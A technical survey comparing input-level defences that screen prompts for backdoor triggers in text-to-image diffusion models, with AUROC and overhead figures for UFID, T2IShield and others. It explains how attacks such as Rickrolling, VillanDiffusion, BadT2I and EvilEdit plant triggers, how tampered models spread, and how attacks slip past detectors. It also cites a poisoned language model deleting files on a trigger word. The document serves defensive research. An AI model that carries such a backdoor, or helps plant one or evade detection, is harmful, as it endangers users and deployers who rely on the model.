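# Screening prompts for backdoor triggers in generative models: detection accuracy against computational overhead

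## Hidden triggers in generative models and the two goals of prompt screening

A text-to-image model is a generative model that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. A well-known example is Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and run. It is a diffusion model, which means it starts from random noise and removes the noise in small steps until an image remains. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker hides in such a model, where it stays inactive until a chosen trigger appears in the prompt. The trigger may be a single character, a word, a phrase or a sentence pattern. Without it, the model draws what the user asked for, so ordinary use does not reveal the backdoor.

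Prompt screening is a defence for people who run a model they did not train. A detector inspects each prompt while the model is in use and flags those that seem to contain a trigger. The detector is of little use if it misses triggers, and it is hard to use in a live service if it takes longer than generating the image. The finished image gives the most direct evidence of a backdoor, but it also takes the longest to obtain.

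### How a backdoor works and how it spreads

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, built an early backdoor for Stable Diffusion. If a prompt for boats on a lake contains a Cyrillic o in place of a Latin one, the model produces pictures of the singer Rick Astley, a reference to the internet prank in which one of his music videos appears unexpectedly. The two letters look the same on screen but have different codes in Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, and the model works from the codes.

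To plant the backdoor, the researchers copied the model's text encoder, the part that converts words into numbers, and kept the original frozen as a teacher. They trained the copy to match the original's output on clean prompts and, at the same time, to convert any prompt with the Cyrillic letter into the numbers the original gives for the attacker's hidden prompt. Planting one backdoor took less than two minutes and changed no other component of the model.

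The attacker does not have to type the trigger. Struppek and colleagues note that some online tools offer to improve prompts by swapping words, and a malicious one could insert the trigger letter. Other attacks use everyday phrases such as "beautiful cat", which an innocent user may well type unaided. The hidden content can be pornographic, violent or politically damaging.

Backdoored models spread because people reuse each other's models. Training a text-to-image model takes huge datasets and a lot of computing power. Most users therefore fine-tune a released model on their own data or hand the training to an outside company, as Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*. Either way, someone else has controlled the weights, the numbers that determine what the model does.

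*VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) describes an attacker who publishes a backdoored model on a site such as Hugging Face, a public library of AI models. The deployer, meaning the person or company that will run the model, downloads it, measures its image quality on clean data and keeps it if the score is good enough. This test does not catch a backdoor, and in one of the paper's experiments the tampered model even scored slightly better than the clean one on FID, a standard measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones. Struppek and colleagues add that tampered models can also reach deployers through web addresses that imitate a trusted publisher's and through malicious code repositories.

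### Three levels of defence

A training-level defence filters suspicious data or disturbs the training so that the model does not learn the link between trigger and target. This deals with the problem at its source, but it requires control of the training, which someone who downloads a finished model does not have.

A model-level defence searches a finished model for the trigger and then repairs the weights, for instance by pruning some of them or by training the model to forget the trigger's effect. Zhai, Li and colleagues, who introduce the detector NaviT2I in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, consider this difficult for text-to-image models because the trigger could be almost any text and the model consists of several modules. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, the paper on the detector SET,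 add that such repairs can lower the quality of ordinary images.

An input-level defence leaves the model unchanged and checks each prompt as it is submitted. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a firewall. The paper, which covers image classifiers, sorts backdoor defences into five families and notes that all but input-level detection usually involve training a model, which many users of third-party models lack the resources to do. A variant rewrites prompts instead of checking them. To neutralise any trigger, the method in *PEPPER* (2025) turns each prompt into a longer one that uses very different wording but describes a similar picture.

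A deployer with little computing power therefore has little choice but to screen prompts. Repairing the model takes computation only once, whereas screening adds computation to every prompt and leaves the backdoor in the weights, where any trigger the screen misses can still activate it. The overhead per prompt depends on how the model generates images.

### Where the computing goes in one image

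Stable Diffusion follows the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). It generates an image in the following steps.

1. The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts them into vectors (lists of numbers). It runs once.
2. The denoiser, a large neural network, receives an array of random noise that is much smaller than the final picture. It predicts how much of the array is noise, and the program removes part of that noise.
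3. The denoiser repeats this on its own result, often for 50 denoising steps in all.
4. The image decoder expands the cleaned array into a full-size picture. It runs once.

The prompt influences every one of those steps through cross-attention, the mechanism by which each region of the image draws on the words of the prompt. For each region the denoiser computes a query vector, and for each token a key vector and a value vector. With these stacked into the matrices Q, K and V, the output is

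softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The product QKᵀ measures how well each region matches each token. The softmax function turns those matches into weights that add up to one, and the weights decide how much of each token's value flows into the region. In a prompt about a dog on a couch, one would expect the regions that are turning into the dog to draw heavily on "dog". A trigger in the prompt has to reach the picture by the same path, and several detectors look for its traces there.

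Generating an image therefore takes one run of the text encoder, 50 runs of the denoiser and one run of the decoder. The denoiser is also far larger than the text encoder, so in the NaviT2I paper Zhai and colleagues compare defences mainly by the number of denoiser passes, a pass being one run of the denoising network on one input. The usual sampling method actually runs the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once without, and amplifies the difference, but they count each step as one pass. Rombach and colleagues report that the strongest diffusion models before theirs, which worked on full-size images, took about five days to produce 50,000 samples on a single A100, a data-centre chip. That is close to nine seconds per image, and the steps for each image cannot run in parallel.

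A full-generation check needs one or more complete generations, so it takes at least 50 passes. An early-step check uses only the first denoising step or steps. Each input tested at the first step takes about a fiftieth of the computation needed to generate an image.

### The attacks that serve as tests

Researchers test their detectors on mostly the same attacks. These attacks alter different parts of the model, but how much of the image they change matters more for detection.

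Some backdoors replace the whole image, as the Rick Astley backdoor and VillanDiffusion do. For VillanDiffusion, Chou and colleagues fine-tuned the denoiser, but not the text encoder, until captions containing the trigger produced one fixed target image. They tried ten triggers and found that the choice matters. If a trigger barely changes the encoder's output, the model cannot distinguish triggered captions from clean ones and produces the target image for both. The nonsense word "mignneko" worked well on both of their datasets. "Anonymous" worked on captions of faces but badly on captions of Pokémon.

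BadT2I, a 2023 attack by Zhai and colleagues, is more selective. In its pixel version, the trigger adds a small preset patch to an otherwise normal picture. The object version swaps one object for another, so a triggered prompt for a dog sitting in an overturned umbrella produces a cat in the umbrella. A third version imposes a style. The attack needs as few as 2,000 training iterations. A second variant of Rickrolling, also by Struppek and colleagues, similarly adds an attribute, such as a style, and keeps the rest of what the user asked for.

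Two further attacks replace one object with another. In *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack*, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023) misused personalisation, which lets users teach a model a new subject from a handful of photographs. They paired a few pictures of a Chow Chow dog with the words "beautiful car", so that the phrase produced the dog. The attack takes minutes. EvilEdit (Wang and colleagues, 2024) requires no training. The attacker directly edits matrices in the denoiser's cross-attention layers so that a phrase such as "beautiful cat" produces a different object.

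| Attack | Part altered | Typical trigger | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, target prompt | Text encoder | Look-alike letter | Whole image |
| VillanDiffusion | Denoiser | "kitty" or "mignneko" | Whole image |
| BadT2I, pixel version | Denoiser | Invisible character, or "I like this photo." | A patch |
| Rickrolling, target attribute | Text encoder | Look-alike letter | Style |
| Personalisation backdoor | Text encoder or denoiser | "* car" | One object |
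| EvilEdit | Denoiser's cross-attention | "beautiful cat" | One object |

The last column matters because many older detectors rely on trigger dominance, the assumption that a trigger fixes the output almost regardless of the rest of the input. These detectors will find the Rick Astley backdoor, which produces the same singer whether the prompt mentions boats, dogs or mountains. They tend to miss EvilEdit, because everything in the scene except the cat still follows the prompt. Newer attacks such as IBA, which hides the trigger in the sentence structure, move even further from trigger dominance.

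The object-swapping attacks also succeed less reliably. When Zhai and colleagues tested NaviT2I, they found that EvilEdit and the personalisation backdoor often failed to activate on captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, so they kept only the triggered prompts that set off the backdoor. This is sensible because there is little reason to detect a trigger that has no effect, but their figures therefore cover only successful attacks, not every prompt containing the trigger phrase.

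### What the defender knows and wants

A threat model describes what the attacker and the defender can each do. The one in the NaviT2I paper is typical. The attacker plants a backdoor and releases the model as clean. The defender is an unsuspecting deployer with limited computing power. They have white-box access, meaning they can read the model's weights and the intermediate values it computes. They know nothing about the trigger or its effect, but have a limited number of benign prompts.

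White-box access is a fair assumption here because the deployer has the model files. The assumption about benign prompts needs more scrutiny, because "limited" can mean very different numbers. Li and colleagues train SET on 1,000 by default, while the detector UNMASK, described below, sets its threshold with 50. Either number is easy to collect for general use, but a deployer with unusual users would have to make sure that the prompts resemble what those users write.

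Zhai and colleagues then state two goals for an input-level defence:

- **Effectiveness:** "accurately distinguishing malicious inputs from benign ones".
- **Efficiency:** "minimizing computational overhead to support real-time deployment".

The two goals come from Hou and colleagues, who wrote them for image classifiers. Their original efficiency goal is somewhat stricter, requiring a detector that works in real time, plugs into an existing system without changes and has minimal impact on the model's response time. Neither version specifies how much overhead is acceptable. A classifier answers in a single pass, so even a few extra passes multiply its running time, whereas an image generator that already makes 50 passes can make several more without a noticeable delay. The same goal therefore allows far more computation for an image generator than for a classifier.

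Two papers from 2026 depart from the pair in opposite directions. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, present UNMASK, a defence for models that write text by diffusion. Such a model starts with an answer in which every position is blank and fills in the blanks over a series of steps. In one poisoned coding model that they studied, adding the word "Please" to a request could make the model output a command that deletes files. Their defender has five goals:

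1. detect inputs that contain a trigger, with few false alarms on clean ones;
2. do so with low runtime overhead;
3. locate the trigger within the input;
4. remove the backdoor from the model;
5. preserve the model's performance on clean inputs.

The first two are the familiar pair. The last two belong to model-level defence, so UNMASK combines screening with repair. Once the detector has found the trigger, the deployer can use that trigger to retrain the model and remove the backdoor.

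*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents NDDL, which has two objectives, detecting backdoored prompts and locating the tokens responsible. Its threat model is nearly the same as NaviT2I's, but efficiency is not among its objectives. The omission fits the method, which follows the image through part of the denoising process instead of stopping at the first step. Leaving out speed is reasonable for overnight audits of stored prompts, but a live service also needs fast screening, so a higher detection score does not by itself make NDDL the better choice there.

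### How to read the accuracy figures

Each of these detectors gives every prompt a score, and a higher score means more suspicion. The deployer picks a threshold and flags everything above it. Suppose that a detector scores ten prompts as follows:

- benign: 1, 2, 3, 4, 7
- malicious: 5, 6, 8, 9, 10

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random benign one. Five malicious and five benign prompts form 25 malicious-benign pairs. The malicious prompt scores higher in all but two of them, where malicious prompts scoring 5 and 6 are paired with a benign prompt scoring 7. The AUROC is therefore 23/25, or 92%. A detector that guesses at random gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%. A figure well below 50% means that malicious prompts tend to score lower than benign ones.

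AUROC does not depend on a threshold, which is why researchers like it for comparing methods. But the deployer has to choose a threshold, and the remaining measures depend on that choice. The false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that the detector flags. The detection rate is the share of malicious prompts that it flags. Accuracy is the share of all prompts that it classifies correctly.

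| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| 7.5 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

Depending on the threshold, a detector with the same AUROC can catch every trigger but wrongly flag one honest user in five, or flag no honest users but miss two attacks in five. A high AUROC shows that a good threshold may exist, but the deployer has to find it without having seen any malicious prompts.

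Accuracy also depends on the mix of prompts. Zhai and colleagues inject triggers into half of their 1,000 test prompts, so a detector that flags everything, or nothing, scores 50%. In real traffic, where triggers are presumably rare, a detector that flags nothing would score close to 100%. Wang and colleagues also report the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate of 5%, which more directly shows a deployer what share of attacks the detector stops if it may wrongly flag one benign prompt in twenty.

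## UFID: comparing several generated images per prompt

A simple way to test a suspicious input is to alter it several times and see whether the output changes. If the output stays the same, a trigger may be forcing it. UFID applies this test to diffusion models by generating several images per prompt and measuring how similar they are. The idea comes from work on image classifiers, which output a label such as "stop sign" instead of a picture.

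### Origins in image classifiers

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, planted a backdoor in a network that classifies handwritten digits, so that it labeled any digit with a small square in the bottom-right corner as a 7. To expose the trigger, they overlaid other digits on the digit under test. The network's predictions varied when a clean 8 was blended separately with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, but it labeled an 8 with the square as a 7 in every blend.

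STRIP turns this difference into a score with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For each blended copy, the classifier assigns a probability pᵢ to every possible label, and the entropy of that copy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy is 0 when one label gets all the probability and reaches a maximum of about 3.3 when ten possible digits share it equally. STRIP averages the entropy over the blended copies. Blending spreads the probability for a clean digit over several labels, but a trigger keeps it on one, so a low average suggests a trigger.

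The researchers set the entropy threshold at the value that would wrongly reject 1% of clean images. At that setting, STRIP missed 1.85% of the digits with the square. It missed no triggered images in tests on traffic signs and small photographs. The tests used 100 blended copies per image, although ten were enough for the traffic signs. Classifying one sign took 4.63 milliseconds, and the ten copies added 6.125 milliseconds.

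Later attacks got past STRIP. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested it on WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image, and on ISSBA, which gives every image its own trigger. STRIP's AUROC on small photographs was 47.5% and 49.8%, no better than guessing. The paper's own detector multiplies all pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, caps them at the maximum, and counts how many of the five copies keep the original label. Its AUROC on the same two attacks was 91.8% and 94.5%. The classifier processed the five copies in one batch, which made the whole service only about 5% slower.

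Brightening has a limit, because pixels that reach the maximum turn white and a bright trigger can disappear among them. Hou and colleagues therefore altered the model instead of the image. Their detector, IBD-PSC, makes five copies of the classifier and multiplies the parameters of the last few batch-normalisation layers by 1.5. These layers rescale the values that pass through the network, and each copy has one more amplified layer than the last. Confidence in the original label tends to fall across the copies for a benign image but stay high for a triggered one, so IBD-PSC flags an image if the average confidence stays above 0.9.

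| Detector | What it alters | Extra passes per image | Reported delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | The image, by blending in others | 100, or 10 for traffic signs | 6.1 ms for 10 |
| SCALE-UP | The image, by brightening it | 5 | About 5% |
| IBD-PSC | The model, by amplifying layers | 5 | Negligible if all copies fit in memory |

These extra passes added little delay because one pass through a classifier takes only milliseconds, and a GPU can process the independent altered copies together. In Stable Diffusion, each altered copy of a prompt needs about 50 denoiser passes, as many as generating the image the user requested.

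### How UFID scores a prompt

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *UFID*, accepted this overhead and applied the idea to diffusion models. For models that generate images from noise alone, UFID adds a little more noise to the input. Noise can't be added to a written prompt in this way, so for text-to-image models UFID adds words to the end of the prompt. Gao and colleagues had suggested replacing random words when the input is text, but that could accidentally remove the trigger, whereas adding words at the end leaves it in place.

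The procedure for a text-to-image model has five steps.

1. Make four copies of the prompt and add a random phrase to each, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer".
2. Generate a complete image from the original prompt and from each copy.
3. Convert every image into a vector with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and calculate the cosine similarity of each pair of vectors. Identical images score 1.
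4. Treat the images as the nodes of a graph, with the similarities as the weights of the lines between them, and calculate the density of the graph.
5. If the density is above a threshold, reject the prompt. Otherwise, give the user the image from the original prompt.

For a graph of M images, the density is

density = (sum of the similarities of all pairs) / (M × (M − 1))

Suppose UFID compares four images, A to D, for each of two prompts. One prompt is a benign request for a dog on a couch. The other contains a trigger that replaces the whole image with a fixed one. The similarities in this example are invented.

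| Pair | Benign prompt | Triggered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| A and C | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| A and D | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| B and C | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| B and D | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| C and D | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Sum | 3.60 | 5.76 |
| Density (sum / 12) | 0.30 | 0.48 |

The added phrases put different things into the dog pictures, so those pictures have a low density. The phrases hardly affect the triggered pictures. Any threshold between 0.30 and 0.48, such as 0.40, separates the two prompts.

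The threshold has to be calculated from benign prompts, and Guan and colleagues use 20 by default. They generate an image from each, calculate each image's average similarity to the other 19, and take the highest average as the threshold. Four images form six pairs, but the density formula divides the pairs' total similarity by 12, so the density is half the average similarity. This does not affect the ranking of prompts or the AUROC, but a deployer must double the density before comparing it with the threshold.

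Another weakness of the recipe is that the 20 images show 20 different subjects, whereas a benign prompt and its altered copies share one. Images of a dog on a couch usually resemble one another more than they resemble images of unrelated things. Some benign prompts may therefore exceed the threshold, particularly long ones, in which two or three added words make little difference. Taking the highest average instead of a typical one gives some protection.

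### The value of working without the model's internals

UFID is a black-box detector, so it needs only the prompts and the finished images. This matters most to a business that uses someone else's model through a web service. The business cannot read the model's weights, so it cannot use detectors that inspect neurons or cross-attention. It can still send five prompts instead of one and compare the images, although it will usually have to pay for all five.

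A deployer who has downloaded the model gains less from UFID. Installation is easier because nobody has to find the right layers or record intermediate values. The same program also runs on any text-to-image model, but it may not detect triggers reliably on all of them. Zhai and colleagues tested UFID on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses a different type of denoising network from earlier versions. UFID's AUROC was 48.3% against the version of Rickrolling that replaces the whole image and 54.5% against the one that changes the style. They found that this model reacts strongly to small changes in the prompt, which made UFID almost useless even against the whole-image version.

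UFID's accuracy also depends on the model that converts the images into vectors. With one version of CLIP, it detected VillanDiffusion on Pokémon captions with an AUROC of 94%. When Guan and colleagues replaced CLIP with a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the AUROC fell to 64%. A similarity measure that requires no trained network gave AUROCs of 84% to 100% on small images from models that take no text, but they did not report its results for text-to-image models.

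### Results from the developers and from others

In their main tests on Stable Diffusion, Guan and colleagues used two narrow sets of captions, one about celebrity faces and one about Pokémon. UFID's AUROC averaged 89% on both. On models that generate images from noise alone, it was close to 100%. Zhai and colleagues then tested UFID on MS-COCO captions, which describe everyday scenes, and obtained an average AUROC of 69.3% over eight attacks.

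| Attack | What changes | AUROC, developers' tests | AUROC, MS-COCO test |
|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion, "mignneko" | Whole image | 94–96% | 99.9% |
| VillanDiffusion, "kitty" | Whole image | not tested | 95.7% |
| Rickrolling, target prompt | Whole image | 90–91% | 72.9% |
| Rickrolling, target attribute | Style | 87% | 69.1% |
| Personalisation backdoor | One object | 81–82% | 64.0% |
| BadT2I, "I like this photo." | A patch | not tested | 62.4% |
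| BadT2I, invisible character | A patch | not tested | 47.6% |
| EvilEdit | One object | not tested | 42.7% |

The attacks included in both sets of tests rank in the same order, but the MS-COCO figures are much lower for every attack except VillanDiffusion. The two teams used different prompts and set up some of the attacks differently, so the cause of the gap is unclear. The MS-COCO test is the better guide for a general-purpose image service, because the service's users will ask for more than faces and Pokémon.

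Accuracy was lower still, averaging 59.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even for "mignneko", UFID classified only 86.6% of the prompts correctly. The almost perfect AUROC for that attack means that some threshold would have classified nearly all the prompts correctly, but the threshold in use was not close to it.

Li and colleagues, who developed SET, repeated the comparison on five attacks. UFID's AUROC was again 99.9% on VillanDiffusion, but it was 49.0% on EvilEdit, 37.4% on Rickrolling, 28.7% on BadT2I and 13.7% on IBA, which hides its trigger in the sentence structure. The low figures mean that triggered prompts usually produced more varied images than benign ones. Reversing the score would not fix this, because the reversed detector would miss VillanDiffusion and a deployer does not know which attack the model contains.

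*BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a third test, in which UFID wrongly flagged an average of 48.8% of benign prompts across eight attack settings. The false-alarm rate was zero for VillanDiffusion but at least 50% in six of the other seven settings.

The reports on speed also differ. Guan and colleagues describe the slowdown on Stable Diffusion as slight, but they used few denoising steps, such as 25, and a server with four A100 chips. Zhai and colleagues ran 50 steps on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, processing one prompt at a time, and UFID took 33.0 seconds per prompt. Zhai and colleagues count four images, or 200 denoiser passes. Guan and colleagues' pseudocode generates five images, but the user would have needed one of them anyway.

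### Why trigger dominance fails for images

Zhai and colleagues attribute UFID's uneven results to its reliance on trigger dominance, the assumption that a trigger fixes the image regardless of the other words in the prompt. Under this assumption, adding words does not change the image, so a set of nearly identical images indicates a trigger. Trigger dominance is often a reasonable assumption for a classifier, because a classifier outputs a single label and a trigger that changes the label changes the whole output.

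Even some classifier backdoors violate the assumption. Gao and colleagues built one whose trigger worked on seven kinds of picture, such as aeroplanes and dogs, but rarely on ships and trucks. The clean and triggered images still had different entropies, but finding a threshold between them would have required some triggered images, which a defender does not have. They concluded that STRIP appeared ineffective against this type of attack.

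A backdoor can control one part of an image while the prompt controls the rest. Suppose that "beautiful cat" makes the model draw a zebra, as an attack like EvilEdit could. When UFID adds its phrases to the prompt, the model draws the zebra in different scenes, for example with Iron Man or in a kitchen. The similarities of four such images might be 0.71, 0.67, 0.61, 0.59, 0.56 and 0.52. Their sum is 3.66, which gives a density of 0.305, almost the same as the 0.30 of the benign dog pictures. The backdoor worked in all four images, but UFID compares whole images, so the different surroundings hide the repeated zebra.

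A patch in one corner affects the overall similarity even less. A style such as black and white gives the images something in common, but they can still show different subjects. This fits UFID's middling result of 69.1% on the Rickrolling version that changes the style.

The version of Rickrolling that replaces the whole image is a borderline case. In Guan and colleagues' tests, its hidden prompt asked for a drawing of a bird with blue eyes, so the subject is always the same but the pose and background can vary. VillanDiffusion, which produces a single fixed picture, is the only attack on which UFID did well in every test. Zhai and colleagues also found signs in the model's neurons of the difference between dominant and less dominant triggers (see the section on NaviT2I).

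Trigger dominance does not fully explain the AUROCs of 28.7% on BadT2I and 13.7% on IBA. If a trigger had no effect on how varied the images are, the AUROC should be about 50%. Both results are well below that, so something about the triggered prompts made their images more varied than those from benign prompts. Li and colleagues do not identify the cause.

In their theoretical argument for UFID, Guan and colleagues describe a backdoor as a second path from the input to the image, which bypasses the normal one and largely determines the result. They prove that, after a small disturbance, clean images will on average lie farther apart than backdoored ones. The proof applies to models that start from noise alone and treats their outputs as normally distributed. It also assumes that clean images vary more than backdoored ones by a certain margin. That assumption is in doubt for a backdoor that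 swaps one object, so the proof does not remove the problem.

They also tested an attacker who knows about UFID and tries to evade it by training the trigger to produce a mixture of the target image and ordinary images. As the share of ordinary images rose, UFID's performance fell, but the triggered outputs also stopped resembling the target. This result is reassuring only if the attacker wants one fixed picture, because an attacker who wants to swap a cat for another object gets varied images without weakening the backdoor.

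### Checking the image against the prompt

Guan and colleagues recognise that UFID struggles when backdoored images are as varied as clean ones. In the object version of BadT2I, for example, a triggered prompt for a motorbike produces a bike, and the densities of clean and triggered prompts were hardly distinguishable. They therefore added a second score, which uses CLIP to measure how poorly the image matches the prompt. A picture of a bike should match a motorbike prompt less well than a picture of a motorbike would.

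With both scores combined, the AUROC was 90% for the patch version of BadT2I, 94% for the object version and 86% for the style version. The tests used only 100 prompts per version, all written by ChatGPT.

BlackMirror tested the match between prompt and image as a detector on its own, again using CLIP. This detector wrongly flagged 42.5% of benign prompts on average. The scores separated clearly for VillanDiffusion but overlapped heavily for BadT2I and EvilEdit, because most of the image still matched the prompt. BlackMirror did not test the combined score, which may do better than either part.

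BlackMirror also generates several images but compares individual objects instead of whole images. It first generates one image from the prompt. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, lists the objects in the image, and a language model lists those in the prompt. Any object that appears in only one of the lists is suspicious. If a prompt for a dog under an umbrella produces a cat under an umbrella, both the unexpected cat and the missing dog are suspicious.

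Such mismatches are also common in ordinary images, where a model may add a tree that the prompt didn't mention. BlackMirror therefore removes some of the correctly drawn objects from the prompt, in this case the umbrella, and generates new images, five by default. The vision-language model then estimates the probability that each image contains the suspicious object. If the cat keeps appearing, or the dog keeps failing to appear, BlackMirror flags the prompt. An accidental tree will usually be missing from some of the new images. Without this second stage, the false-positive rate averaged 93%, and with it the rate was 15.1%.

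BlackMirror replaces trigger dominance, the assumption that a backdoor fixes the whole image, with the weaker assumption that it produces the same change each time. In Li and colleagues' tests, BlackMirror caught 95.4% of triggered prompts on average, compared with 79.6% for UFID, and raised less than a third as many false alarms. UFID did better on VillanDiffusion, where it flagged no benign prompts and BlackMirror flagged 28.1%.

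BlackMirror is more accurate than UFID but no faster. Li and colleagues note that both detectors spend most of their time generating images, and that this step takes equally long in each. BlackMirror then needs about three further queries to the vision-language model per prompt, on average. It can replace UFID where the user has no access to the generative model's internals, but the user still has to wait for several complete images.

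## T2IShield and Dynamic Attention Analysis: reading attention during one full generation

UFID has to generate several images because it works only from finished images. A deployer who has the model files can instead record what happens inside the model while it generates one image. T2IShield records the cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each region of the image draws on each word of the prompt. Its successor, Dynamic Attention Analysis (DAA), uses the same maps but stops after the first few denoising steps. A third detector, GrainPS, examines the text information that enters cross-attention, and its formulas require no denoising.

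### How a trigger changes the attention maps

At each step, the denoiser produces one attention map for every token in the prompt. In a benign generation, the maps for different objects are strong in different parts of the image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *T2IShield* that a trigger removes much of this difference by making the other words' maps resemble its own, which they named the assimilation phenomenon. They attribute this to the trigger having to suppress the other words to produce its target image.

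T2IShield studied two backdoors that replace the whole image. Under Rickrolling, a triggered prompt's attention maps become alike in both shape and strength. Under VillanDiffusion, they become alike in shape, but some words keep stronger maps than others, so the triggered prompt looks more like a benign one.

T2IShield has two tests for this effect. Both average each token's attention map over all 50 denoising steps, then measure how the averaged maps differ from one another.

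### The cheap test: one number for the spread

The simpler test is Frobenius Norm Threshold Truncation (FTT). The Frobenius norm measures the size of a grid of numbers: square every number, add the squares and take the square root. FTT subtracts the mean map M̄ from each token's map Mᵢ, takes the norm of the difference and averages the result over the L tokens:

F = (1/L) Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ − M̄‖

A low F means that the maps are alike, so FTT flags a prompt if F falls below a threshold.

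Suppose an image has four regions, two on the left and two on the right, and the prompt has two words. The attention values in this example are invented.

| | Benign prompt | Triggered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Map for "dog" | 5, 5, 1, 1 | 5, 5, 1, 1 |
| Map for "couch" | 1, 1, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 2, 2 |
| Mean map | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4.5, 4.5, 1.5, 1.5 |
| Distance of each map from the mean | 4 | 1 |
| F | 4 | 1 |

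In the triggered prompt, both words act mainly on the left side of the image, so F is low. Wang and colleagues' threshold of 2.5 would separate these two prompts. They chose it by comparing 3,000 benign prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts written by real users, with 3,000 triggered ones.

### The finer test: how the maps vary together

F measures only the total spread, so maps that vary in different ways can have the same F. The second test, Covariance Discriminant Analysis (CDA), keeps more of the structure and has four steps.

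1. Write each token's map as a vector and shorten it to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the maps vary most.
2. Calculate the covariance matrix of the shortened vectors sᵢ, where s̄ is their mean: C = (1/(L − 1)) Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)(sᵢ − s̄)ᵀ. The matrix records how each pair of the 20 numbers varies together, and it has the same size for short and long prompts.
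3. Take the matrix logarithm of C. Covariance matrices form a curved space, and the logarithm moves them into a flat one where a simple classifier works.
4. Classify the result with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the line along which benign and triggered examples separate best.

Step 4 needs labelled examples, both triggered and clean. A deployer who does not know the trigger has to take the triggered examples from known attacks and hope that an unknown attack resembles them.

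The developers report accuracy as F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged prompts that really are malicious, with recall, another name for the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

CDA's F1 averaged 88.9% over the two attacks and FTT's 86.5%, on prompts with different triggers from those used to set up the tests. T2IShield also set up each test on one attack and tried it on the other.

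| Attacks used for set-up | Test | F1 on Rickrolling | F1 on VillanDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | FTT | 95.0% | 78.0% |
| Both | CDA | 90.8% | 86.9% |
| Rickrolling only | FTT | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| Rickrolling only | CDA | 93.0% | 79.0% |
| VillanDiffusion only | FTT | 94.7% | 76.9% |
| VillanDiffusion only | CDA | 79.7% | 81.5% |

CDA's finer analysis helps on VillanDiffusion when CDA has been trained on examples of that attack. Both tests then caught about 95% of the triggered prompts, but a third of the prompts that FTT flagged were benign, compared with a fifth for CDA. When CDA was not trained on the attack being tested, it beat FTT by only 1.5 points on VillanDiffusion and trailed it by 15 points on Rickrolling. CDA's main drawback is therefore that it needs examples of the attack it is meant to detect.

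### What the claim of low cost covers

Wang and colleagues describe both tests as running in real time, at 9.4 milliseconds per prompt for FTT and 11.7 for CDA on an RTX 4090. These times cover only the analysis, which cannot start until the model has produced the attention maps for all 50 steps. Their appendix also reports generation time, measured on a slower card, an RTX 3080. Generation took 14.0 seconds, and FTT added 9 milliseconds (0.06%) while CDA added 36 (0.25%).

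The claim holds for a deployer who would have generated the image anyway (see the section "How the computational overhead is counted"). Even then, T2IShield rejects a prompt only after the deployer has run a whole generation.

Zhai and colleagues timed both tests on an RTX 3090, including the generation. FTT took 7.445 seconds per prompt and CDA took 7.467, so CDA's extra analysis added only 22 milliseconds. Both took less than a quarter of UFID's time. Neither figure includes the image decoder, because the tests need only the attention maps.

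T2IShield can also search a flagged prompt for its trigger. It splits the prompt in half, generates an image from the first half and compares it with the original image. If the two are not similar enough, it tries the second half. It keeps splitting whichever half reproduces the original image until one token remains. If neither half reproduces it, T2IShield dismisses the alarm. The search takes about 39 seconds, so it is used only on flagged prompts. Editing the text encoder to treat a located trigger like an empty prompt cut the attacks' average success rate from 97% to 1%.

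### Accuracy on attacks that change only part of the image

The developers tested T2IShield only on attacks that replace the whole image. Zhai and colleagues ran it on the same eight attacks and MS-COCO captions they used for UFID.

| Attack | What changes | FTT, AUROC | CDA, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, target prompt | Whole image | 95.4% | 94.1% |
| VillanDiffusion, "kitty" | Whole image | 84.8% | 92.6% |
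| VillanDiffusion, "mignneko" | Whole image | 85.0% | 98.0% |
| Rickrolling, target attribute | Style | 50.3% | 80.2% |
| BadT2I, invisible character | A patch | 51.2% | 62.1% |
| BadT2I, "I like this photo." | A patch | 48.7% | 70.7% |
| Personalisation backdoor | One object | 63.0% | 68.5% |
| EvilEdit | One object | 51.2% | 57.8% |
| Average | | 66.2% | 78.0% |

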